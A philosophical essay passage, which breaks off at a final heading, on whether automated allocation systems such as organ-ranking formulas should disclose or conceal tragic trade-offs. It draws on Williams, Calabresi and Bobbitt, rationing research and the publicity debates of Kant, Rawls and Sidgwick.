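# Whether Automated Decision Systems Should Make Tragic Trade-offs Explicit or Obscure Them

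## What tragic trade-offs are and how a system can show or hide them

A tragic trade-off is a choice that sacrifices one deeply held value to another of the same standing, such as one person's life to another's. Doctors, judges and officials have long made such choices. Automated decision systems, which are programs that score, rank or sort people to decide or influence what happens to them, are now used in many of these choices. Some rank patients for a scarce organ, some distribute risk among the people on a road, and some score defendants under fairness standards that no single score can satisfy together. Whoever builds or runs such a system has to decide how much of the sacrifice to state openly. People usually think better of openness, but some lawyers, philosophers and economists think that concealing part of the sacrifice protects commitments worth keeping.

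### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel et al., 2000) sorts trade-offs by whether the values at stake are sacred, meaning that a community treats them as infinitely important and refuses to compare them with ordinary goods. Most trade-offs trouble nobody. Paying someone to clean the house, for example, is a routine exchange of money for free time, both ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one. In the paper's example, a hospital director can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that will save a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and doctors' salaries. A tragic trade-off sets sacred values against each other, as when the same director has one liver and two equally sick boys, aged five and six, who both need it to live.

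On their account, the act of comparing makes a taboo trade-off offensive. A parent who names a price for a child has already failed as a parent, however high the price. Choosing between the two boys isn't offensive in this way, because a life is at stake on both sides.

The line is less firm than these examples suggest. The director has one liver because donors are scarce, and the supply of donors depends partly on what a health service spends on finding them. Asking why there is only one liver shifts the question from who gets a scarce good (a second-order decision) to how much of it there will be (a first-order decision), which again involves money. Tetlock and colleagues also concede that when a community calls a value infinite, it is stating a preference that its choices may contradict. Published weights in an allocation formula can make any such contradiction easy to see, and that alone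 might tempt the people who run the system to withhold them.

### Moral remainder

In a tragic trade-off, a claim or regret remains even after the best available choice. Philosophers call this the moral remainder. The standard account comes from Bernard Williams's "Ethical Consistency", an essay in *Problems of the Self* (1973) that compares conflicts of belief with conflicts of desire.

A desire, unlike a belief, can persist after a person decides against it. Suppose a man believes that a certain person became a minister in October 1964 and that this person is a Conservative. If he then learns that no Conservative became a minister that month, he has to give up one of these beliefs, and once he decides which, he no longer holds it. John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) gives the contrasting example of a summer he could spend either on holiday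 in Aruba or on a fellowship in New York. Discovering that he cannot do both weakens neither desire, and if he picks Aruba, his desire for New York remains as regret. People also regret losing beliefs, but Williams attributes this regret to a desire: a father who must stop believing that his son survived a shipwreck grieves because he wanted the belief to be true.

Williams argues that moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire. Someone who breaks a promise for good reason may still try to make it up to the person he let down, and we would think less of him if he felt no need to. Williams's extreme case is Agamemnon, the Greek commander of legend who kills his daughter so that his fleet can sail. Agamemnon may have had sound military reasons and may accept them, but he still lies awake, in Williams's words, "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty".

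If Williams is right, ranking second in a scoring system does not show that a patient's claim was mistaken. This is easy to miss because a ranked list looks like a settled conflict of belief.

Not everyone accepts Williams's step from regret to a surviving duty. Allyn Fives (2024) objects that Williams still has to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was overridden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* makes a related point with the example of an army medic who amputates a leg with too little anaesthetic. She will regret the pain intensely, and rightly, without believing that she did wrong. Remorse includes that belief, so anyone who insists that overriding a person's claim calls for remorse has assumed the dilemma that the feeling was supposed to prove. This objection seems correct, and it means that the feeling alone cannot show that a duty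 survives.

Danaher takes from the philosopher Lisa Tessman two grounds that do not depend on feelings. One is that values are plural. Freedom, equality, security and privacy share no common scale, so a gain in one does not cancel a loss in another. The other is that people cannot replace one another. Each person is unique and equally valuable, so a doctor who saves one patient has not met her obligation to another. The case of the two boys rests entirely on this second ground, because the same value is at stake on both sides. Danaher admits that both grounds are open to dispute, but he thinks it may be enough if they seem true to people or if people cannot rule them out. For example, someone unsure how to rank freedom against well-being will still wonder about the choice after making it.

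In *Moral Failure*, Tessman separates negotiable moral requirements from non-negotiable ones. A negotiable requirement stops binding people when something outweighs it, because other goods can substitute or compensate for what was lost. A non-negotiable requirement still binds people even when nobody can meet it, so only some conflicts leave a remainder. According to the review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a requirement is non-negotiable when the value has no substitute and breaking the requirement imposes a loss that no one should have to bear. Keeping a patient from dying on the waiting list for a liver is a non-negotiable requirement, while keeping a patient's place on the list for a hip replacement might be negotiable.

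### Two denials that tragic choices exist

Some philosophers deny that anyone ever faces a genuine dilemma, in which two duties bind, neither outweighs the other and nobody could perform both. One denial starts from the principle that "ought implies can": nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Take Danaher's physician, who has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and the means to save only one. Applied to her, the proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy runs like this:

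1. She ought to save the older patient.
2. She ought to save the younger patient.
3. She cannot save both.
4. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both (the "agglomeration principle").
5. If she ought to do something, she can do it.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 imply that she ought to save both patients, but steps 3 and 5 imply that she has no such duty, so at least one step must be false. People who deny that moral dilemmas exist reject the separate duties in steps 1 and 2, often replacing them with a single duty to save one patient or the other.

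Williams drops step 4 instead. Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both, and Williams thinks it far from self-evident that "ought" combines in a way that "want" does not. Tessman drops step 5. In *Rocks and Hard Places*, an essay for the London School of Economics, she suggests that people's experience of facing impossible requirements is a hint that the principle sometimes fails. Dropping either step leaves a problem, because the encyclopedia has a second proof that uses neither. Saving the younger patient means not saving the older one, so a duty to save the younger seems to bring with it a duty not to save the older. The physician then has a duty to save the older patient and a duty not to. Defenders of dilemmas usually reply that duties do not transfer in this way, but the entry describes the principles behind this proof as harder to give up than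 steps 4 and 5.

The other denial is consequentialist, meaning that whether an act is right depends on its results. The physician might compare the quality-adjusted life years (years of life, marked down for poor health) that each rescue would yield. Her duty is then to choose the rescue with the larger total, and she no longer has a duty to perform the other. Williams answers that she may act for the best by following such a rule, but that this doesn't show the other claim never applied.

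If those who deny that moral dilemmas exist are right, a hospital that makes the correct choice does not wrong the patient it passes over, but it may still owe that patient an explanation. The encyclopedia gives the example of a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team over Belinda and still owes Belinda a conversation. More generally, people who justifiably override an obligation often ought to explain themselves to whoever lost by it. A consequentialist has a further reason to want the weights disclosed. If there is one correct answer, a wrong weight sends organs to the wrong patients, and outsiders cannot catch the error if the weights are hidden. However, a consequentialist may also have a reason to hide the weights if secrecy produces better results. The dispute over dilemmas therefore affects whether the hospital owes the patient an apology or only a justification, but it doesn't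 settle whether the hospital should explain its decision.

### One score, two patients

An invented example shows what there is to disclose. A hospital has one organ and scores each patient from 0 to 1 on urgency (how soon the patient will die without it) and on benefit (how much life the patient stands to gain). It combines them as

score = w × urgency + (1 − w) × benefit

where the weight w fixes how much urgency counts against benefit. Patient A has 0.9 for urgency and 0.3 for benefit. Patient B has 0.5 and 0.8.

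| Weight on urgency | A's score | B's score | Who gets the organ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.59 | A |
| w = 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.68 | B |

A's lead over B is 0.9w − 0.5, which is zero at w ≈ 0.56. A lives if w is above that value, and B lives if it is below. No medical fact about either patient changes at 0.56, so the hospital, or whoever acted on its behalf, made a moral choice in setting w.

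The hospital could disclose any of the following:

- That the values conflict: the most urgent patient is sometimes not the one who would gain most, and one organ cannot serve both.
- Their order, for instance that urgency counts for more than benefit. This is less informative than it sounds. At w = 0.52 urgency still has the larger weight, and B wins by 0.64 to 0.61.
- The weights themselves.
- The effect on groups. If patients over 60 tend to have lower benefit scores, a lower w moves organs towards the young. Nobody can read that off the formula; somebody has to run the score over a whole waiting list and count.
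- The reason given to the loser. At w = 0.7 a doctor could tell B that she stood to gain more from the organ than the person who received it, and that the hospital gave priority to a patient closer to death.

Rule-level disclosure means publishing the general rule and its weights. Case-level disclosure means telling a particular person which value the system gave up in her case, and why. A hospital can do either without the other. If it publishes the formula, B can use her own figures to calculate her score of 0.59, but she cannot see why A scored higher without A's figures, which are part of A's medical record. A doctor can also give B an honest reason for the decision while the formula remains unpublished.

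### Ways of hiding a trade-off, and from whom

Concealment here means any arrangement that keeps a trade-off from the people it affects. Most plainly, the hospital can lie by telling B that the score measures only medical need. It can also stay silent, publishing no formula and waiting to see whether anyone asks. Or it can be vague, telling B something true that she cannot use, such as that it "balances urgency and benefit". All three require somebody at the hospital who knows the answer, and a persistent questioner can in principle get it from them.

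Complexity can also hide a trade-off. The hospital could replace its formula with a model trained on hundreds of variables, in which no single number corresponds to w. Danaher points out that designers can build systems that combine many considerations without making clear how they weigh them, much as a human official might. If asked about the weights, the hospital could then truthfully say that it does not know them. Delegation lets the hospital refer B to the software company, or to "the system". Danaher discusses the charge that firms use delegation to launder their own agency, with Facebook as the example. When antisemitic advertisements turned up on its platform, Facebook pointed to the complexity of its algorithm and denied responsibility. The last way to hide a trade-off is to avoid finding out about it. If nobody counts organs by age group, there is no figure to disclose. This form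 is also the hardest to prove, because deliberate ignorance and ordinary neglect both leave no figures on file.

A system can show a trade-off to some people and hide it from others. The designer who set w = 0.7 knows about the trade-off, but the official who approved the system may have seen only a summary, the patient may get only a letter with a date on it, and the public may get nothing. A regulator's full access to the formula does little for B unless somebody explains the trade-off to her. If the system is complex enough, even the designer may be unable to tell what it sacrificed.

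There are five competing positions on how much of a tragic trade-off should be made explicit. The first is that a society sometimes does better to hide tragic choices, because openly refusing to save someone would damage its commitment to treating lives as priceless. The second is that a rule may bind people only if its makers could state it to them openly. The third is a defense of vague goals, whose supporters reply that people who disagree deeply can still act together under such goals, and that software requiring exact weights may prevent this. The fourth is Danaher's proposal to hand some tragic choices to machines, including opaque machines, so that no human has to bear the burden of having made them. The fifth is partial disclosure, whose supporters would reveal some parts of a trade-off to some audiences and defend discretion about the rest.

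## The case for concealing tragic choices

The view that a society may do better to hide some of its tragic choices owes most to *Tragic Choices* (1978), by the American law professors Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt. They studied how societies distribute goods so scarce that some people will die without them, drawing most of their examples from medicine.

*Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory* (Hackney, 2014) retells a story that Calabresi later used to illustrate the problem. An evil deity offers society a gift that will make life more enjoyable, in exchange for the horrible deaths of 1,000 random people a year. Calabresi argues that cars are such a gift. People accept road deaths every year but shy away from the thought that others die for their enjoyment.

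### Splitting the decision in two

Bobbitt's 2020 Time essay on the Covid-19 pandemic gives modern examples of the book's main distinction. Deciding how many ventilators to make is a first-order decision, and deciding which patients get them is a second-order decision. Splitting the choice this way already hides part of it. Legislators who set a budget for kidney machines do not name anyone who will die for lack of one. The doctor who turns a patient away did not set the budget, so the legislators and the doctor can each honestly hold the other responsible.

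### Four methods and the values they offend

According to a review of the book in Kirkus Reviews, Calabresi and Bobbitt considered four ways of distributing such goods (markets, politically accountable bodies, lotteries and custom) and found each untenable on its own.

A market would sell time on a kidney machine to whoever paid most. This would put a price on life and give rich people a better chance of living than poor people. Calabresi separated these two objections in a later book, which the Cato Institute reviewed, by distinguishing goods that are loathsome to price at all from goods that are loathsome to distribute according to unequal wealth. Giving every patient the same sum to bid with would answer the objection about wealth, but the bids would still put a price on life.

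Politically accountable officials could choose which patients to treat without charging anyone, but they would have to explain to voters why they passed some people over. Calabresi thought people don't want a government to tell them "too obviously" that some lives are not worth saving.

A lottery avoids both setting a price and explaining the choice. Perry and Zarsky, in *Tragic Allocation Challenges in the COVID-19 Era*, report that ethicists value lotteries partly because the decision-maker is left with a clean conscience. But a lottery makes no use of what doctors know, so a patient who would gain thirty years of life has the same chance as one who would gain a month. Bobbitt calls lotteries "anti-scientific" for this reason.

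A custom is a practice that people follow without anyone announcing it. Mechanic (1995), in *Dilemmas in rationing health care services*, describes how British doctors at first assumed that younger patients should have priority for dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure. Far fewer elderly people received it in Britain than in other countries. A custom like this violates both equality and honesty, but people may not notice for years.

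A jury can also decide a terrible question without giving reasons. Its members come from the public and disband after one case. When an American jury awards damages for a fatal accident, it sets a monetary value on a life, but only for one family and after the death. Calabresi says that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, prices lives and safety "in ways that do not lead to the heavy moral costs" of doing so directly. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and he thinks this indirectness is part of what the money pays for.

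### Dialysis in Seattle and London

In the early 1960s, doctors in Seattle had far more patients with kidney failure than dialysis machines. They set up a committee to share the burden of deciding who should live, as *Chronic Kidney Disease* recounts. The committee considered patients' social and personal circumstances. According to *What if some patients are more “important” than others?*, people called the group the "God committee" and criticized it fiercely. In 1972 Congress passed a law giving Americans with end-stage kidney failure access to dialysis through Medicare, the federal health insurance program. *The Grand Challenge of Nephrology* presents the law as a response to the committees' predicament, and as the first time treatment for a specific disease became an entitlement. The number of patients on dialysis then grew dramatically.

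In the book's terms, Congress ended a second-order dispute by changing the first-order decision, but it didn't end scarcity. Money spent on dialysis could no longer pay for something else, and the people who lost out had no committee to blame and probably never knew. Dialysis itself remained scarce elsewhere. *Chronic Kidney Disease* cites an estimate that between 2.3 and 7.1 million people died without access to it in 2010.

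The first patients in an early dialysis program at London's Royal Free Hospital became known as the "Lucky 13". *Harveian Oration 2025* reports that nobody now knows exactly how the hospital chose them. Shaldon, who pioneered the treatment there, later said that the people best suited to long-term dialysis had, among other things, a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and sufficient income. People attacked the Seattle committee for this kind of social judgment, but they had much less to criticize in London.

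Calabresi and Bobbitt concluded that societies most often cycle between methods of making tragic choices. Any method serves some values and neglects others. People who care about the neglected values attack the method until society reforms it, and the reform then neglects something else. Over several decades, this cycle keeps any value from being abandoned for good. For example, the Seattle committee let the community take part in decisions but treated patients unequally. Federal funding restored equality and the idea that no price is too high to save a life, but it sacrificed thrift.

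Kirkus Reviews complained that Calabresi had no theory for settling the tension between values and methods. He could answer that no theory can settle a conflict between values that have no common measure. A harder problem for cycling between methods is that a patient, unlike a society, lives through only one phase of the cycle, so the 1972 law did nothing for someone the Seattle committee had rejected in 1963.

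### The argument for hiding

The case for concealment that people draw from these ideas has four premises:

1. A society lives partly by its commitment to treating life as priceless.
2. Openly pricing lives, or openly refusing to save someone, degrades that commitment.
3. The commitment can survive if the society hides how it allocates.
4. Losing the commitment would be worse than losing some honesty.

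It follows that a society should sometimes hide its tragic choices.

The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that some commitments consist partly in refusing to compare. The parent mentioned earlier, who names a price for a child, breaks a commitment of this kind. On this view, pricing does damage even when nobody behaves differently afterwards. NHS Providers' *Time to transform the rationing debate in NHS care* raises the separate problem that comparison is difficult when it asks whether any single scale could weigh the suffering of depression against that of diabetes. A better scale might help a health service with that problem, but it would not help a good parent, who is committed to not making the comparison at all.

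Raz's point supports the claim that open pricing degrades the commitment to treating life as priceless, but it also weakens the claim that hiding the price preserves that commitment. A parent who secretly works out the price has still broken the commitment. If treating life as priceless means refusing to compare, officials who compare in secret have already stopped doing it, even if the public still believes they refuse. A defender of concealment can reply that the commitment belongs to the public and that only a few officials have to compromise it, but the public then keeps its commitment only as long as it does not find out about the comparisons.

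The premise about pricing is also limited in scope, since it is most plausible for first-order decisions, which weigh money against lives. A hospital with one liver and two dying patients could publish its rule for choosing between them without putting a price on either life. Publishing the rule might still suggest that one patient's life counts for less than the other's, especially if the rule favors the young. That would damage a commitment to people's equal worth, but hiding the rule for that reason would need a separate argument.

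### Implicit rationing in health care

Health policy researchers have had much the same dispute about rationing. In explicit rationing, a stated rule determines who goes without treatment, while in implicit rationing, doctors decide case by case within a fixed budget. Mechanic accepts explicit limits on budgets and on the spread of expensive new technology, but wants doctors to have discretion over individual patients.

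Mechanic's main reason is that no rule written in advance can allow for the differences between seriously ill people, including how much each wants the treatment. A rule will therefore cover some people who care little about treatment and exclude others who care a great deal, and those excluded will keep fighting. Small groups with sympathetic cases can turn the press against a rule. For example, some British health districts decided not to pay for in vitro fertilization, then relaxed the exclusion after controversy. He thinks that waiting lists restrain spending with less conflict than outright prohibitions.

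Joanna Coast, a health economist, argued against explicit rationing in *The rationing debate. Rationing within the NHS should be explicit* (1997), partly because it causes distress. A patient who learns that a treatment exists and that the health service has refused it suffers from this knowledge as well as from the illness. Citizens who help write the rule suffer too, because they take part in denying someone care. David Hunter, another defender of implicit rationing, says it is difficult to weigh one person's wellbeing against everyone else's.

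Denying care distresses even people who believe in rules. In the Norwegian interviews reported in *Rationing cancer treatment*, all the cancer doctors endorsed explicit criteria for setting priorities. They also worried about the patient in front of them and distrusted the central body that made the decisions.

On the other side, *Our Certain Fate* (Maynard and Bloor, 1998) reports that Len Doyal considers explicit criteria essential to "the moral management of health care". Keeping the criteria from patients may make doctors' lives easier, but it does not serve patients or taxpayers. This is a good answer to the point about patients' distress. A woman who believes that nothing more can be done for her may be calmer than one who knows that the hospital refused her. But she also won't appeal, ask for a second opinion, try another hospital or write to her representative, and when her life is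 at stake, that could easily harm her more than the distress would.

Much of Mechanic's case is for discretion, which a doctor can use without hiding anything. He discusses American insurers that refuse to authorize treatment a patient's own doctor thinks would help, and says it seems right to expect the doctor to tell the patient. His arguments about variety and flexibility would therefore allow a hospital to do without a published formula, but they don't show that it should withhold its reason from B, the patient in the earlier example who loses the organ at w = 0.7.

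Mechanic also argues that implicit rationing works because patients trust doctors to act as their agents. *Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands* cites a definition of bedside rationing as withholding a beneficial service because of its cost to someone other than the patient. A doctor who does this is not acting purely as the patient's agent, so the patient's trust is partly mistaken in exactly the cases where the system relies on it. Mechanic acknowledges the danger. He writes that American patients would trust their doctors much less if they knew how far financial incentives had created conflicts of interest, and he expects them to find out.

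### Who gains from hiding

Hiding tragic choices lets officials escape blame, doctors avoid painful conversations, and healthy citizens keep a flattering picture of their society, but it harms the patients who go without treatment. To say that hiding is worth the loss of honesty is to treat these different people as a single person who gives up some honesty and keeps something more valuable.

Mechanic concedes that knowledgeable and aggressive patients do better under implicit rationing than docile ones, and that doctors can mistake their own social prejudices for medical judgments. He mentions a respected British kidney specialist who thought having a job was a proper criterion for dialysis, because "only the minority wish to live on charity". A hospital would probably not publish such a criterion.

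Mechanic also uses a story from Seattle to show that explicit rules fail too. In 1961 he was having lunch with the head of the dialysis unit when they heard that the state's senior senator wanted treatment for a friend. The committee might not have approved the friend, so over lunch they planned to give him dialysis as a research subject instead. Mechanic concludes that rich and powerful people will always find a way around explicit criteria. But the friend was treated through an exception that neither the committee nor the public knew about. The story shows that rules are weak when insiders can quietly make exceptions, which is at least as much an argument against hidden discretion as against rules.

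Older people in Britain seem to have long been disadvantaged in health care. Chinitz (2014) recalls in *Governing the allocation of scarce resources* that *The Painful Prescription*, which he dates to 1986, described how British patients over 65 were subtly denied dialysis. Grimley Evans (1997) wrote in *The rationing debate* that the National Health Service (NHS) discriminated against older people despite explicit government statements. He considered this best documented in heart disease, where poor treatment led to early deaths.

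Mechanic reads the dialysis case differently, noting that the British preference for the young was never absolute and that the proportion of elderly patients on dialysis rose substantially over time. He suggests that a formal age limit might have been less fair. Perhaps so, but it would also have given older patients a rule to challenge. Americans argued publicly about the Seattle committee, and its open refusal to save some patients helped lead Congress, within about a decade, to fund treatment for nearly everyone who needed it. The two countries differed in wealth and in how they paid for health care, so this comparison proves little by itself. Still, it counts somewhat against the view that openness weakens a society's commitment to saving lives.

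### Bobbitt's essay on the pandemic

By 2020 Bobbitt favored openness. In Time he called for "priority protocols", rules that state the order in which people will receive a scarce good. He argued that without them each doctor serves the patient at hand, which can produce gross inequalities of wealth and race. The lack of protocols also reduces honesty, which he ranked with efficiency and equality. He also appealed to the principle that a state owes a public justification to the people it coerces, which is close to the publicity condition.

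He acknowledged that openness had gone badly in some places. University Medical Center in Paterson, New Jersey, and Elmhurst Hospital in Queens both withdrew their protocols when they became public. This supports Mechanic's prediction that explicit rationing is unstable, and experiments on taboo trade-offs give some reason to expect public outrage. But protests can also be a healthy sign, because people who protest against a ranking of lives are defending the commitment that openness was expected to destroy.

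Explicit rules do sometimes last. A dialysis program in the Western Cape of South Africa wrote guidelines that sorted patients into three priority categories. According to *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness*, the drafters included patients, laypeople, lawyers and ethicists. The program made its methods public and offered appeals, and the provincial health department formally adopted the policy. The New Jersey and Queens protocols came out in an emergency and apparently without such preparation, so how a hospital introduces a rule may matter as much as whether the rule is public.

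Bobbitt did not think any single protocol would be satisfactory. He proposed alternating between several protocols in a random sequence, so that each neglected value eventually gets priority. This would make the cycling described in *Tragic Choices* deliberate and much faster.

Alternating between rules preserves a chance for people whom a single compromise rule would shut out, as the invented hospital from earlier shows. With a weight of 0.7 on urgency, patient A gets the organ, and with a weight of 0.4, patient B does. If the hospital settled on the average, 0.55, B would win by 0.635 to 0.630, and patients like B would beat patients like A every time. If it instead drew one of the two original weights at random for each organ, patients like A would win half the time.

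A drawback of the lottery is that patient A could lose and die while another patient in her condition wins and survives, and the hospital would have no medical reason to give A's family for the difference. The hospital would also have to announce the lottery, because if only the staff knew about it, A's family would see two similar patients treated differently and probably suspect favoritism.

Finally, Bobbitt argues that subterfuge will not work for long, because people will collect and review the data on the pandemic and discover what choices were made. Records have this effect even when people make the decisions. *Disparities in dialysis allocation* audited the committee that allocated dialysis at Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town, covering every new patient it considered from January 2008 to December 2012. Such an audit requires the hospital to keep records and someone to review them,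 and no one can now do this for the Lucky 13. Bobbitt's prediction is therefore too confident as a general rule. But where a hospital does keep good records, hidden allocation can protect a commitment only until someone reviews them.

### Whether a stored algorithm can act as a jury

An opaque program, like a jury, can give an answer without reasons, but it can still be tested after the decision. Anyone with access to the stored program can check in seconds what the answer would have been if the victim had been twenty years older, whereas nobody can reassemble twelve jurors to ask them.

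Suppose that an auditor cannot read the hospital's code but can enter invented patients. She enters one with A's scores, 0.9 for urgency and 0.3 for benefit, and another with 0.5 for urgency. She then raises the second patient's benefit until the ranking flips, which happens at about 0.57. At that point the two scores are equal:

0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.5w + 0.57(1 − w)

This gives w ≈ 0.4, so she has recovered the hidden weight from the program's answers alone. A model with hundreds of variables has no single w to recover, but she can still change only a patient's age and see who loses. Adding a random element wouldn't stop her, since she could run the same case a thousand times and count the outcomes.

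The hospital could block access to the program, but secrecy would depend on the discretion of anyone who holds a copy, including future employees and the software company, and of any court that could order its release. The hospital could also delete the program after each decision, but then it couldn't find or correct its own mistakes.

A jury's silence also differs from this kind of secrecy. The public can usually attend the trial, knows what question the jurors had to answer and hears the verdict. Only the jurors' reasons stay private, and the jurors are fellow citizens who had to hear the evidence and agree on an answer. A patient whom a secret program ranks second may not know that patients were being ranked.

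## The case for making every binding rule public

Under the publicity condition, a rule can bind people only if its makers could state it to them openly. By this standard, a hospital that secretly ranks patients wrongs them even if its ranking saves as many lives as possible. The main versions of the condition differ in how much disclosure they require.

### Kant, Luban and Rawls

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known version in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He says that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it (its maxim) is incompatible with being made public. One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small one that divides its territory. If the large state announced this policy, small states would unite against it or rival powers would fight over the small state, and the policy would fail. Kant takes that failure as a sign that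 the policy is unjust.

Kant's publicity test requires only that a maxim could survive being announced, not that anyone announce it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains. Passing the test also proves little. Kant himself says that a ruler with decidedly superior power has no need to hide his plans. Similarly, a hospital that controls every donor liver in a region could announce that it favors its director's friends, and patients would stay on the list because they have nowhere else to go.

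David Luban's *The Publicity Principle* (1996) contrasts a tradition from Plato to Machiavelli that treats lies as a tool of government with the Enlightenment belief that ordinary citizens can think about politics without a guide. Luban also sees a practical benefit in actually announcing policies, since officials are more likely to write policies that could withstand publicity if they expect the public to see them.

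John Rawls's version requires more. He wanted principles of justice to serve as a public standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks down into three requirements:

- The principles still work when everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does.
- They are definite enough, and depend on accessible enough information, for people to tell what they demand.
- People can check whether others comply, at least in aggregate. Residents can see whether a town is mostly free of litter without following each other around.

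Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, so applying his requirements to a hospital's formula extends them. The invented formula from earlier, with a weight w of 0.7 on urgency, is definite. Its benefit score is less accessible, because a patient cannot forecast her own years of life. The hospital could let others check compliance by publishing yearly totals of who received organs, without disclosing anyone's medical record.

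The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justice often demands things nobody can specify or check. People in wartime Britain expected everyone to "do his bit", though no one could have said exactly how much sacrifice that meant. Cohen thought a good-faith effort was enough. Rawls's defenders can reply that a vague demand is tolerable when the burden it puts on people is much smaller than the good it does. But a tragic trade-off sets a life against a life, and the encyclopedia notes that the reply doesn't settle cases where burden and benefit are equal. The reasons behind the reply still seem to apply to such cases, since people who give up a great deal need to know that the rule requires it of them and that others aren't evading it.

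### Respect, correction and consent

There are three main grounds for publicity, and they call for telling different people at different times.

Respecting the people bound by a rule requires telling them what the rule is. Rawls thought citizens have a strong interest in understanding and endorsing the constraints they live under. A hospital does not serve this interest by filing its formula only with a regulator, or by publishing a formula that patients cannot understand.

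Correcting errors requires only that someone competent can find them, so a few auditors with full access might do this better than the public. Luban argues that officials have no special claim to be right. Wise people and leaders are both few, he writes, but "it hardly follows that the leaders are wise".

Openness can also make decisions worse. The encyclopedia cites research on central banks by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, which found that experts with careers to protect are less likely to voice dissent when their deliberations are public. Brian Kogelmann's *Secret Government* (2021) argues that many defenses of transparency are weak and that the objections based on its costs are as strong as the good defenses. The research on central banks, however, is about publishing deliberations. A hospital committee could argue about w in private and then publish the number it chose, with its reasons.

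Consent requires disclosure before people commit themselves. Patients' consent is mostly hypothetical, because someone with liver failure can hardly refuse to join the only waiting list, but organ donors can refuse. A person who signs a donor card has some idea of how the hospital will use her organs, and if that idea is false, her consent is defective.

### The utilitarian case for secrecy

Henry Sidgwick made the classic argument against the publicity condition in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). A utilitarian judges acts by how much happiness they produce. If others find out about an act, they may copy it, resent it or stop trusting whoever did it, and any of these can change that amount. The same act can therefore be right if it stays secret and wrong if it becomes known. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to deny that results alone determine what is right.

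Sidgwick illustrates the point with celibacy and lying, either of which would be a disaster if everyone practiced it. Society can openly permit celibacy, because most people will want to marry anyway. But it cannot openly permit useful lies, because people's aversion to lying would fade once they knew that lying was legitimate. The case for concealment drawn from Calabresi and Bobbitt rests on the same reasoning, that people's commitment to treating life as priceless would fade if the trade-offs were made openly. Sidgwick adds that the view that secrecy can be justified should itself be kept fairly secret.

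Bernard Williams used the dismissive name "Government House utilitarianism" for an arrangement in which a small class knows the real principle and manages everyone else with a simpler one. The name refers to the residences of British colonial governors, and it implies that the arrangement is insulting even when it produces good results.

In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick's view that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. They argue that accepting this view helps explain why people should be consequentialists even while disapproving of some of the theory's implications. In a stock example, a surgeon could kill one patient undetected and use the organs to save four others. A consequentialist can say that the killing would be right if it stayed perfectly secret, and also that people should go on condemning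 such killings, because nobody would be safe in a hospital if the condemnation stopped.

The philosopher Brad Hooker, whom de Lazari-Radek and Singer criticize, replies in *Publicity in morality*. His theory, rule-consequentialism, selects rules by their results and then judges acts by the rules. He requires moral rules to be suitable for wide public knowledge, for teaching and for justifying one's behavior to others, which excludes secret exceptions. So someone can choose rules for their results and still insist that the rules be public. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could ask why suitability for teaching should determine what is right. That question is hard to answer without assuming that morality is something people share, which is the point in dispute.

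Sidgwick's argument is weaker as advice to institutions than as a point about the logic of utilitarianism, because it assumes that the people keeping the secret are enlightened. Luban answers that whether they are depends on how societies select their leaders. Whether the person who sets w is enlightened likewise depends on how that person was selected, and a hospital may have picked them for skill with software or budgets.

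### A rule that works only while secret

Publicity is hardest to defend when a rule does good only if it stays secret. The encyclopedia's example is a police operation against a local mafia. If the police announced the date, the mafiosi would hide, but that does not make the operation unjust. A defender of Kant can restate the maxim as a general policy of raiding criminals without warning, which the police can safely announce. Similarly, a hospital could announce that it rechecks some clinics' urgency scores without saying which clinics.

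Deceiving donors is a harder case. Suppose donors want their organs to go to the sickest patients, but giving them to the patients who would benefit most would yield more years of life per organ. If the hospital did this openly, some donors would withdraw.

| Policy | Organs per year | Years of life per organ | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly favor urgency | 100 | 8 | 800 |
| Openly favor benefit | 70 | 10 | 700 |
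| Announce urgency, secretly favor benefit | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

Sidgwick's reasoning favors the third policy if the secret is safe. Suppose instead that discovery would cut donations to 50 organs, which the hospital would then have to allocate by urgency, for a total of 400 years of life. If p is the chance of discovery, secrecy and open urgency come out equal when

1,000(1 − p) + 400p = 800

which gives p = 1/3. If donations also stayed at 50 for three more years, discovery would cost 1,600 years of life compared with openness, and the break-even chance would fall to 1/9. A hospital that keeps good records may find it hard to get the risk that low. But a utilitarian who put the chance at one in twenty would still deceive the donors.

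The third policy fails Kant's test at first, because announcing it would drive donors away. However, the encyclopedia describes a similar policy that passes when worded more generally. In its example, the true goal of the courts is peace, but they let people believe it is justice because people then accept verdicts more readily. Announcing this would defeat the purpose, but officials could safely announce a broader maxim, that they will let people believe in one legitimate goal whenever this best serves another. Kant does not say how general a maxim should be, so the hospital's policy can pass or fail depending on how it is worded.

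Luban objects to this kind of rescue because officials who hide their reasons for secrecy "conceal the very fact that they have awarded this permission to themselves" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Publicity*). He also suggests a better test, in which an announced policy's failure is a sign of injustice only if the cause of the failure is itself partly justified. Mafiosi who hide from the police have no fair complaint, but donors who withdraw do, because the hospital used their gift for a purpose they had not accepted.

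Luban's version gives the right answer in both cases, but whoever applies it must first judge whether the donors' complaint is fair, which the test was supposed to help them do. A hospital could easily persuade itself that its donors merely misunderstood the formula. The test therefore seems more useful for finding out who would object to a rule, and why, than for proving that the rule is unjust.

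### Nussbaum's tragic question

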